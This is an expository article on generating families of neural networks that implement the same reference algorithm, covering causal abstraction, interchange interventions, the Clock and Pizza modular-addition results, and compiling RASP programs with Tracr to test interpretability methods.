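# Generating families of neural networks that implement the same algorithm, for testing interpretability claims

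## What it means for two networks to implement the same algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a trained neural network to recover the algorithm it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts the network's weights, a large set of numbers, until the outputs are right. Nobody writes the algorithm down, so researchers have to infer it afterwards. They produce either a description ("sort the list, then compare neighbours") or a circuit, meaning the parts of the network, and the connections between them, that produce its behaviour on a task.

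Such a claim is hard to test because nobody knows the true circuits of the networks that people care about. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *INTERPBENCH* that a protocol for checking circuits is valid only if it separates true circuits from false ones. Most of the published support is causal. Researchers alter the activations (the numbers that flow through the network on a given input) and see whether the circuit predicts the change in the output, but different ways of altering activations yield different results. Some evaluations instead compare circuits with ones that people worked out by hand, which are themselves uncertain interpretations.

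The other approach is to fix an algorithm in advance, called the reference algorithm, and make a network that carries it out, called an implementation. The compiler Tracr does this for small programs. A single network with a known algorithm is still a weak test of an interpretability method, because the method may succeed through some quirk of the network's weights. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero. A crude method that reports every part with a non-zero weight could therefore score well on them and be useless on any ordinary network. More refined methods can benefit from less obvious accidents, such as a circuit that happens to sit in the early layers.

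Such luck is less likely when a method is tested on a family, meaning a set of implementations of one reference algorithm with different weights and often different architectures. The method's answer should stay the same across the family and change when the method is applied to a family with another reference algorithm. Both requirements are necessary, because a method that always returns "sorting" meets the first and one that merely copies out the weights meets the second. The informative comparison is between families that solve the same task by different algorithms, since families that perform different tasks can be told apart by their outputs alone.

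Generating networks that implement the same algorithm requires a definition of "same algorithm" that is stricter than "same outputs" but looser than "same weights". The usual definition comes from the theory of causation.

### Parts, variables and interventions

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, single numbers) and keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it, so that later layers can use it. Attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) do the computing. An attention head moves information between positions by taking a weighted average of what they hold. If a head at the third position gives half its weight to each of the first two, and they hold 10 and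 20, it delivers 15. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

A causal model is a graph of variables in which each variable has a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from the values of its parents. Once the inputs are set, the mechanisms determine the value of every other variable. Writing a computation in this form lets one intervene on it, which means replacing the mechanism of a chosen variable with a constant and recomputing the variables downstream. The reference algorithm is the high-level causal model, with a handful of variables. The network is the low-level causal model, with a variable for each head and MLP, or for each neuron for more detail.

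A circuit is a part of the network's graph that can by itself reproduce the network's outputs on the task. Many researchers also require it to be the smallest such part. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) drops that requirement because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable.

An alignment connects the two models by assigning each variable of the reference algorithm a group of low-level parts and a translation from the group's activations to the variable's values. The groups do not overlap, and some parts may belong to none. The alignment is a hypothesis about where the network stores each variable, and the standard test is the interchange intervention, also called resample ablation or activation patching. An experimenter runs the model on a base input, but sets a chosen part to the value it would have on a second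 input, the source, and records the output. Unlike an arbitrary number, the inserted activation occurs on some real input, so there is a definite high-level value it can represent.

### Two ways to add three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces its method with a network that adds three numbers without error. The paper's hypothesis is that the network first adds *a* and *b*, keeps *c* aside, and then adds *c* to the result. A rival hypothesis is that it adds *b* and *c* first. Addition is associative, so (*a*+*b*)+*c* and *a*+(*b*+*c*) are equal for every input, and testing the network on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two hypotheses.

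An interchange intervention on the intermediate sum can distinguish the two algorithms. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* uses (1, 3, 5) as the base, for which both algorithms output 9, and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the first algorithm, the intermediate sum is 1+3 = 4 on the base and 4+5 = 9 on the source. Replacing the 4 with the 9 and leaving *c* at 5 changes the output to 14. In the second algorithm, the intermediate sum on the source is 5+6 = 11, and adding the base's *a* = 1 gives 12.

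Some inputs can't distinguish the two algorithms. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), the pair in the 2021 paper, both algorithms give 12. The two results coincide whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount between base and source. For digits from 0 to 9, that happens in 67,000 of the million possible pairs, so a randomly drawn pair distinguishes the two groupings about 93% of the time.

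Four small networks illustrate what the test detects. Each has one hidden layer and adds correctly, and the source is (4, 5, 6) for all four.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Neuron that takes its source value | Output on (1, 3, 5) | Output after the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *a*+*b*; *c* | *a*+*b* | 9 | 14 |
| B | 2(*a*+*b*); *c* | 2(*a*+*b*) | 9 | 14 |
| C | *a*; *b*+*c* | *b*+*c* | 9 | 12 |
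| D | *a*+*b*; *a*+*b*+*c*; *c* (only the second feeds the output) | *a*+*b* | 9 | 9 |

Networks A and B have different weights. B doubles *a*+*b* on the way in and halves it on the way out, and the translation in the alignment accounts for the factor of two. A and B respond the same way to interventions, so they count as two implementations of (*a*+*b*)+*c*. Network C behaves the same as A and B but uses a different algorithm.

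D comes from the 2021 paper, where it serves as a warning about probes, which are simple models trained to read a quantity off the activations. Probes for *a*+*b* and for *c* both succeed perfectly on D, yet neither neuron affects the output. The network contains the sum *a*+*b*, but only the intervention reveals that the computation doesn't use it.

### The general definition

What the example does for one variable, the theory of causal abstraction requires for all of them. Geiger and colleagues took over the notion of constructive abstraction from the computer scientists Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern. The fullest treatment for neural networks is by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. Let L be the network, H the reference algorithm, τ the map that translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm,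 and ω the map that translates interventions; the alignment determines both maps. H is a constructive abstraction of L if, for every low-level intervention *i* that has a high-level counterpart ω(*i*),

τ(state of L under *i*) = state of H under ω(*i*).

A network implements an algorithm under a given alignment if and only if intervening on the network, running it and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm.

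The definition allows the network to be much messier than the algorithm. In a fully connected network, the part that holds *a*+*b* also receives input from *c*, and its activations may even correlate with *c*. The network can still meet the definition as long as *c* doesn't affect the role that part plays. Several neurons may also represent one variable. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose weights they set by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes as input and should output True if both pairs match or neither does. The reference algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, one for whether the second does, and an output that compares them. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons represent the first variable and the next four represent the second. The remaining hidden neurons don't represent any variable. With three shapes there are 81 inputs,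 which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two. The accompanying code confirms that the network and algorithm agree on all of them.

Exhaustive checks like this are possible only for toy networks, and trained networks seldom fit an algorithm perfectly. Researchers usually measure the degree of fit with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. For example, network C has an ordinary accuracy of 100%, but if we test it against the wrong hypothesis, (*a*+*b*)+*c*, by aligning the intermediate sum with the neuron that holds *b*+*c*, its IIA over all pairs of digit triples is 6.7%. Aligning the sum with the other hidden neuron, or with both, raises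 the IIA only to 10%.

A low score under one alignment does not rule an algorithm out, because the right alignment may not have been tried. A variable may be spread across many neurons, and *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such variables by rotating the activations. Allowing a wider range of alignments makes a fit easier to find, and one network can then fit several algorithms. Philosophers of cognitive science face the same question of which mappings to allow when they study brains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses causal abstraction to explain when a physical system implements a computation, which also requires deciding which mappings are admissible.

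### Sameness needs a level of detail

Computer scientists have looked for a definition of "the same algorithm" that does not depend on anyone's choice of variables, with discouraging results. Identical behaviour is too loose a criterion. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) gives the example of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points of a graph. A fast algorithm and a brute-force search through every possibility return identical answers, but nobody would call them the same algorithm. Requiring identical code is too strict. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats algorithms as classes of essentially similar programs, but concedes that what counts as similar is partly subjective.

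Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures the intuitive notion of two algorithms being the same. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The textbook version repeatedly takes the remainder of a division, while the version closer to Euclid's own text repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It is debatable whether these are the same algorithm, since the second spells out in several steps what the first does in one. The two become indistinguishable when written for a Turing machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes, because the natural way to divide on such a machine is by repeated subtraction.

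Sun and Toneva prove that if two networks count as running the same algorithm whenever their descriptions match at *some* level of detail, then any two networks with the same behaviour run the same algorithm. This is because each network can be described as a single function from input to output, with no variables in between, and these descriptions match whenever the outputs do. In the addition example, this means deleting the intermediate sum, after which both groupings become "output = *a*+*b*+*c*". At the other extreme, if every neuron were a variable and there were no freedom in translating its values, networks A and B would run different algorithms because one of them doubles a number.

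The definition of a family therefore stipulates the level of detail through the reference algorithm's list of variables. A network belongs to the family if the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under a permitted kind of alignment. Sun and Toneva call the reference algorithm an "interpretation" to mark its dependence on the chosen level. "Same algorithm" always means "same at this level", so an interpretability method that reports finer differences between two members of a family has not necessarily made an error.

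### Many algorithms or many networks

A researcher who can train only a fixed number of networks can cover many algorithms or train many networks for each algorithm. InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, has one trained network for each of 86 known circuits, while Sun and Toneva have 100 networks for each of six reference algorithms. If a method finds the right parts in most of InterpBench's circuits, its score is unlikely to depend on one algorithm that happens to suit it. Researchers can also compare methods on the same large set of circuits. But each circuit appears in only one set of weights, so when a method fails on a circuit, the benchmark cannot show whether the algorithm or that particular network caused the failure.

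The second design can separate the two because it shows how much a method's result varies while the algorithm stays fixed. It also keeps behaviour nearly constant, since all six algorithms decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. However, the algorithms cover a narrow range, and four of the six begin by sorting the list. Success in telling them apart is therefore weak evidence that a method could distinguish algorithms for translation or arithmetic, and even weaker evidence that it could identify whatever a large language model does.

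## Training many networks on one task does not give one algorithm

The easiest way to collect networks that do the same job is to train repeatedly on one task, each time with a new random seed for the starting weights and perhaps a different width or number of layers. The trained networks have different weights and nearly identical outputs. They would form a family if training always led to the same algorithm. Some researchers expect roughly that, based on the universality hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Results on modular addition, a standard test case in interpretability, cast doubt on that expectation.

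### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible inputs and discarded any network that made a mistake on the rest.

Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had reverse-engineered a network of this kind and found an algorithm that Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. It has three steps:

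1. The network places each number on a circle. The number *t* sits at angle *wt*, with coordinates (cos *wt*, sin *wt*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/59, and the whole number *k* is the circle's frequency.
2. It adds the two angles, using the identity cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and its counterpart for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer *c* a score (a logit) of cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

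Step 2 requires multiplying one input by the other. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the values it moves by weights that also depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which requires only addition. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, straight across the face. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. In general, all pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network must work out which line the midpoint is on and ignore the side. Doubling the angle does this, since twice 3 is 6 and twice 9 is 18, which is also 6. For an angle *t*, |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is a good approximation of cos 2*t*, and an MLP can easily build absolute values from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers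 and turn negative ones into zero. The resulting score is

|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| · cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The extra factor is a drawback of the Pizza, because opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre whatever their sum. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite when the modulus is 59, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

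### How the researchers told them apart

A network can answer every question correctly with either algorithm, so Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that networks give to possible answers. They compared a transformer with ordinary attention to one with constant attention, in which every position gets the same weight regardless of the input.

Their main measure, distance irrelevance, takes the score that the network gives to the correct answer and divides its typical spread among inputs with the same difference *a*−*b* by its spread over all inputs. A value near 0 means that the difference explains almost all the variation, as expected from the Pizza's extra factor. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

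Gradient symmetricity, the other measure, compares how the scores respond to a small change in the first number's embedding (the vector that represents it) and in the second's. The responses match in the Pizza, where only the sum of the embeddings matters, but generally differ in the Clock, where each input multiplies the other. Gradient symmetricity was 99.37% for constant attention and 33.36% for ordinary attention. The first figure is weaker evidence for the Pizza than it looks, because constant attention passes on little except the sum of the embeddings, so the gradients would be nearly symmetric whatever the MLP did with that sum.

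The researchers also reduced the embeddings to one circle at a time. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores. The Clock formula still explained about 75%, because the two formulas share a factor. A wrong description of a network can therefore fit its outputs fairly well. Even the right description leaves a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed the angle-doubling by listing the MLP's outputs for all inputs, without explaining how the MLP produces them.

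### Which settings changed the algorithm

To find out what determines whether a network learns the Pizza or the Clock, Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in a proportion they call the attention rate, from 0 (constant) to 1 (ordinary). In one-layer networks of fixed width, low rates produced the Pizza and high rates produced the Clock, with a sharp change in between. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks. They attribute this to extra width making the linear layers more capable, while each attention weight remains a single number.

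Networks only tend to fall on the expected side of the boundary. At a width of 1,024 and with fully ordinary attention, the researchers obtained a network that met their criteria for the Pizza after several tries. Width and architecture still affect which algorithm a network learns, which is a problem for anyone building a family because they would vary those same settings to make its members diverse.

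A single network can also run several copies of an algorithm, each on a circle with its own frequency. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so one copy can make up for another's errors on that pair. With only one circle left in its embeddings, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4%. Some circles come in pairs, with numbers that are nearly opposite on one lying close together on the other, although the second circle hardly affects the trained network's answers. Zhong and colleagues suggest that some networks may run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others, in which case neither name fits the whole network.

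Most of the networks did not fit this scheme. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The other networks' embeddings lay along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for future study.

### Are they really different algorithms?

Two later papers by largely the same group dispute the contrast, in different ways. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) treat the Clock and the Pizza as two versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. They compare the two to programs that search a graph in the same order but store the list of nodes left to visit differently.

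Their abstract algorithm is an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number below 91, for example, is fixed by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate is in both sets. A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split up like this, but a neuron whose activation rises and falls as a wave can still respond to a set of candidates that lie close together at its frequency, and several frequencies together single out one answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found about that many in trained networks. In MLPs with one to four layers, they could replace every neuron with a fitted wave and keep the accuracy at 100%.

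Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock does not occur in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and grouped the neurons in the MLP's first layer by frequency. If attention had already added the angles, the inputs to these neurons would trace a circle. In both networks, the inputs filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance.

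The team then trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. The distributions for ordinary and constant attention were 0.024 apart on a standard measure of distance. Those for a plain MLP that adds the embeddings were 0.097 and 0.124 away from the two attention types. All these differences are statistically significant, so the distributions are nearly the same but not identical. An MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added was clearly different. Its neurons represented a torus, the surface of a ring, which keeps apart nearly opposite pairs that the disc squeezes together. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as the same kind of solution, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc.

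This is good evidence against the Clock's second step, at least as Zhong and colleagues described it. It is weaker evidence that all the networks run one algorithm, because it concerns the shape of the activations, while the causal definition depends on how a network responds when someone sets a variable by hand. The result of such a test would also depend on which variables the reference algorithm has. Networks of both types may well qualify if the variables record only which set of candidates each frequency picks out, but the disc counts against both types if one variable is the summed angle just after attention. Researchers have not agreed on the level of detail at which to compare algorithms. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that one task has several algorithmic solutions, and also cites the work that unifies them.

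Nguyen's work on modular multiplication shows that an apparent difference between algorithms can easily come from how they are described. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply use all frequencies, while networks trained to add use only a few. Nguyen attributes this contrast to the basis those researchers used to write out the learned pattern, and concludes that it doesn't reflect a difference in algorithm.

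### Three ways to add up absolute values

In modular addition, the architecture strongly affected the classification. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, kept the architecture fixed and still got three algorithms. A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Theirs generated small MLPs with 16 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and one output, which compute the L1 norm of their inputs (the sum of the absolute values). The setting β controls how heavily training penalises complexity, measured by how much information the hypernetwork needs to specify the weights. They trained with 33 random seeds and generated networks across a wide range of β.

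They had expected only one algorithm, which they call double-sided. It uses two hidden neurons for each input, one for positive values and one for negative:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The pudding algorithm, the most common in their experiments, uses the fact that |*x*| = 2 ReLU(*x*) − *x*. A single neuron can do the subtraction for all inputs at once, so with 16 inputs the pudding algorithm needs 17 neurons instead of the double-sided algorithm's 32. For the list (3, −2), the double-sided algorithm computes 3 + 2 = 5, while the pudding algorithm doubles the positive part to get 6 and then subtracts the sum of the list, 1, to get 5. The third, the convexity algorithm, adds up the outputs of many neurons whose weight vectors point in random directions. The result is a bowl-shaped function that only approximates the L1 norm.

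Liao and colleagues first recognised the algorithms by eye, in drawings that pull strongly connected neurons together and push the others apart. They then defined two numbers, computed from the first layer's weights, to sort the networks automatically:

- Double-sidedness is high if every input has both a strong positive and a strong negative connection to the hidden layer, relative to the typical weight.
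- The strongest connection is the largest weight in the layer, ignoring its sign. A low value points to the convexity algorithm.

The networks fell roughly into three clusters on these measures, and the researchers drew the boundaries by hand. The convexity algorithm always appeared first in training and often remained when β was high. The double-sided algorithm was the most accurate and the hardest to learn. Two networks from this set may therefore use different algorithms because one trained for longer.

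Once someone has identified the algorithm, a hypernetwork can be a convenient way to generate more implementations of it. Some of the hypernetworks that Liao and colleagues trained assigned hidden neurons to inputs at random, so a new seed gave new weights for the pudding algorithm. These hypernetworks could also generate working networks for input sizes they had never trained on. However, the generated weights are unusually tidy. When the researchers trained the same MLP directly with Adam, a standard optimiser, it reached a lower error but was much harder to interpret. They only hypothesise that it uses a messier variant of the pudding algorithm, with several neurons per input and mixed signs.

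### Measuring the variation in 3,400 recurrent networks

The studies described so far sort networks into named algorithms. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured how much networks differ without naming the algorithm each one uses. Recurrent networks process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state forward. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits, and also ask whether training on one task gives one algorithm. An earlier study, *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021), found that the varied behaviour of such networks came from a handful of mechanisms.

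Huang and colleagues trained 3,400 networks, 50 for each combination of task and settings. The four tasks were to remember the latest signal on several channels, to compare two pulses separated by a delay, to generate sine waves of a requested frequency, and to track a position from speed and direction. Training continued until the error fell below a fixed threshold for the task. The researchers then measured the variation within each group of 50 at three levels:

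- For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences or delays twice as long as in training and took the standard deviation of the errors.
- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule to how each network's internal state changes over time, and averaged the distance between these rules over all pairs of networks, ignoring rotations and reflections.
- For weights, they took the distance between the recurrent weight matrices after matching up the neurons as well as possible, since the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

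| What increased | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Feature learning | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Network size | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Regularisation | Fell | Fell | Fell |

Feature learning is how much training changes a network's internal representations from their random starting state. Regularisation here is a penalty that pushes weights towards zero or a simpler overall pattern. The result for size holds only when feature learning stays constant. Widening a network in the usual way also weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied.

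The networks in a family should have different weights but perform the same computation, and the first row of the table comes closest to that. Huang and Rajan (2026), in a summary of the study under the same title, advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use harder tasks, larger networks or regularisation. Larger networks and regularisation also make the weights more alike, so the resulting family would be a less demanding test.

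Similar dynamics do not prove that networks share an algorithm. With stronger feature learning, the networks' dynamics on the training task became more similar, but their behaviour on longer sequences varied more. If they had all run one algorithm that also covered longer sequences, they would have agreed there too. Huang and colleagues count networks with similar training error as equivalent and leave tasks with several qualitatively distinct solutions to future work.

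### Realistic networks without an answer key

The advantage of sets like these is that ordinary training produced most of the networks. They contain the parallel copies, half-used circles and mixed signs that occur in practice and that networks compiled directly from a program lack. They are also a good check on conclusions drawn from a single network. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures among networks trained on the same task, and recommends repeating an analysis over independent runs to separate robust features from accidents of one run.

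The problem with using these networks to test interpretability methods is that someone has to work out each network's algorithm afterwards, using interpretability methods. In AlgZoo, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, nobody has yet explained most of the networks. Even when labels exist, they can be wrong. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that attention passes a disc of midpoints to the MLP in both Clock and Pizza networks. A benchmark built from those two labels in 2023, before this finding, would have penalised a method for reporting it. Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) avoids the problem by fixing the algorithm first and training the network to follow it.

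## Writing the algorithm down and compiling it into a first network

A family starts with a reference algorithm that is precise enough to turn into weights. Researchers often write it in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021). Each RASP operation corresponds to a computation a transformer can perform, so a compiler can translate a program into a working network without any training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents such a compiler.

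### The operations of RASP

A RASP program computes with whole sequences. It starts from the input tokens and the indices, which number the positions from zero. These correspond to the embeddings that a transformer receives as input. Three kinds of operation then build new sequences:

- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, for example by tripling every index. It corresponds to an MLP.
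- Select compares every position with every other and records whether a condition holds for the pair. The resulting grid of yes and no corresponds to the attention pattern of a head.
- Aggregate averages the values at the positions that each position has selected. This corresponds to a head moving information.

One select and one aggregate make up an attention head. RASP can also count how many positions each position selects. If every letter of "hello" selects the letters equal to itself, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

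RASP leaves out whatever a transformer cannot do. It has no loops that run longer for some inputs than for others, and whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions. Weiss and colleagues point out that it is also limited to tasks a person knows how to program. They do not expect anyone to write a strong language model or a translation system in RASP or any other programming language.

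### A program worked by hand

The program frac_prevs computes, at each position, the share of tokens so far that equal "x". Weiss and colleagues use it to check brackets, by subtracting the share of closing brackets from the share of opening ones. In Tracr's version it has three lines:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. In the second line, each position selects itself and everything before it, so the first position selects one token and the fourth selects all four. The third line averages is_x over the selected positions, which gives 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4.

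These lines also define a causal model in which the tokens determine is_x and is_x determines frac_prevs, so the effect of an intervention is easy to work out. If someone sets is_x to 1 at the third position, even though the token there is "c", the output becomes 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. An implementation must give the same output under the same intervention.

### From program to weights

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

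1. It traces the program into a graph, with the tokens and indices at one end and the output at the other.
2. It lists the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum length are fixed in advance. For frac_prevs with at most three tokens, the values are 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 1.
3. It translates each operation separately. Elementwise operations become MLPs, and each pair of select and aggregate becomes an attention head.
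4. It assigns these components to layers. Attention and MLP layers have to alternate, and every operation must come after the ones it depends on. Tracr uses rules of thumb here, so the network is sometimes deeper than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to those of every other variable, and reserves them through all layers.
6. It merges components that share a layer and writes out the weight matrices. The size of the network follows from the program.

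A categorical variable gets one direction for each possible value, with an activation of 1 along the current value's direction and 0 along the others (a one-hot encoding). A numerical variable gets a single direction, and the activation along it is the value. An MLP that maps one categorical variable to another is a lookup table.

Attention needs more care because a real head turns scores into weights with the softmax function, which gives even unselected positions a positive weight. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 by default, so a selected position in frac_prevs scores 100 and an unselected one scores 0. The unselected position gets less than 10⁻⁴³ times the weight of the selected one.

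A head must also select at least one position, because its weights have to add up to 1. Tracr therefore requires a marker at the start of every sequence, which a head selects when no other position matches. The marker also makes counting possible. A head that selects the marker and *w* other positions can output 1/(1+*w*), from which the next MLP recovers *w*.

Tracr cannot compile every RASP program as written. In general, it rejects selections that join two conditions with "and" or "or", because an attention head compares only one vector from each of the two positions. The original RASP program for sorting uses such an "or" to break ties between equal numbers. Lindner and colleagues instead add to each number a small multiple of its position before sorting. The result is the same, but the intermediate values differ, so at a fine enough level of detail the two programs implement different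 algorithms.

### What the compiled network looks like

The compiled frac_prevs network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, meaning the tokens, the positions and a constant 1. The other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. On "x a c x", leaving out the opening marker, these two dimensions change as follows:

| Layer | What it does | is_x | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Writes the tokens, positions and constant | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
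| Attention 1 | Nothing | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| MLP 1 | Compares each token with "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | Averages is_x over the tokens so far | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | Nothing | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Only one MLP and one attention layer carry out the program's steps. The MLP must come first, but Tracr's transformers always begin with attention and end with an MLP, so the compiler adds an idle attention layer at the start and an idle MLP at the end.

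The compiler records which direction holds which variable, so it produces the alignment along with the network. Compiling also makes it easy to get two networks that behave identically but compute differently. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two RASP programs that detect an "a" followed directly by a "b". One applies a single joint rule, while the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and whether the current one is "b". The two programs gave the same output at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four letters.

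### Why the compiled network is a poor test subject

Each variable in the frac_prevs network sits on its own axis, so anyone who prints the activations can nearly read off the program. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the axes to hide this, but the network would still be unrealistic in other ways. Its variables would remain at right angles to one another, whereas there is some evidence that trained networks use superposition, fitting in more features than they have dimensions by letting features share directions. Attention would still be all or nothing, and the idle layers would remain. Tracr's networks also lack layer normalisation, a rescaling step that ordinary transformers have. An interpretability method could use these properties as shortcuts, along with the many zero weights that Gupta and colleagues noted.

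Researchers disagree about how much a test on such networks can show. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argue in *TracrBench* that a method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's simpler ones. On this view, failure on a compiled network counts against a method, although success proves little. They consider Tracr's networks suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues also treat such tests as a minimum requirement, but they add that some methods might rely on features that only real networks have. Such a method could fail on a compiled network and still work on real ones, so it is worth looking for the cause of a failure before rejecting the method.

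A compiler also does not produce a family of networks, because none of the six steps is random. The same program, vocabulary and maximum length always give the same weights.

### Compressing the network

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by shrinking the residual stream. They froze the compiled weights and trained a single matrix *W* that maps the original *D* dimensions to a smaller number *d*. Every layer reads from and writes to the smaller stream through *W*. Training minimised the sum of two errors:

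error in the final output + Σᵢ (original output of layer *i* − compressed output of layer *i*)².

The second term is there to keep the compressed network on the original computation.

For frac_prevs, about 6 dimensions were enough to match the original 14. With 8 dimensions, *W* discarded the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need to tell apart. The token "x", is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept their own dimensions, although the first two overlapped somewhat because they carry nearly the same information. The position numbers also shared directions, which does little harm because only one is active at a time. The compressed network therefore has superposition among variables that are all known.

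For a program that sorts distinct numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original (1 would mean they point in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The original network encodes it as a one-hot vector, while the compressed one appears to represent it as a single number. They conclude that the compiler's annotations are no longer an exact ground truth.

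This doesn't prove that the compressed network runs a different algorithm, because under the causal definition a network can change its encoding and still implement the same algorithm. But cosine similarity can't distinguish a new encoding from a new computation, so the compressed network is only a candidate implementation until someone tests it with interchange interventions.

### Newer compilers

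Later compilers do more to extend the range of programs that can be compiled than to make the resulting networks realistic. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language that replaces Tracr's lookup tables with short lists of rules. A table needs an entry for every combination of inputs, so six variables with ten values each require a million entries. Rules only have to cover the cases in which something changes. ALTA also supports loops by reusing the same layer weights. One of its programs checks whether a sequence of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s by passing a running answer one position further in each layer. The compiled networks still have one-hot variables, all-or-nothing selection and no layer normalisation.

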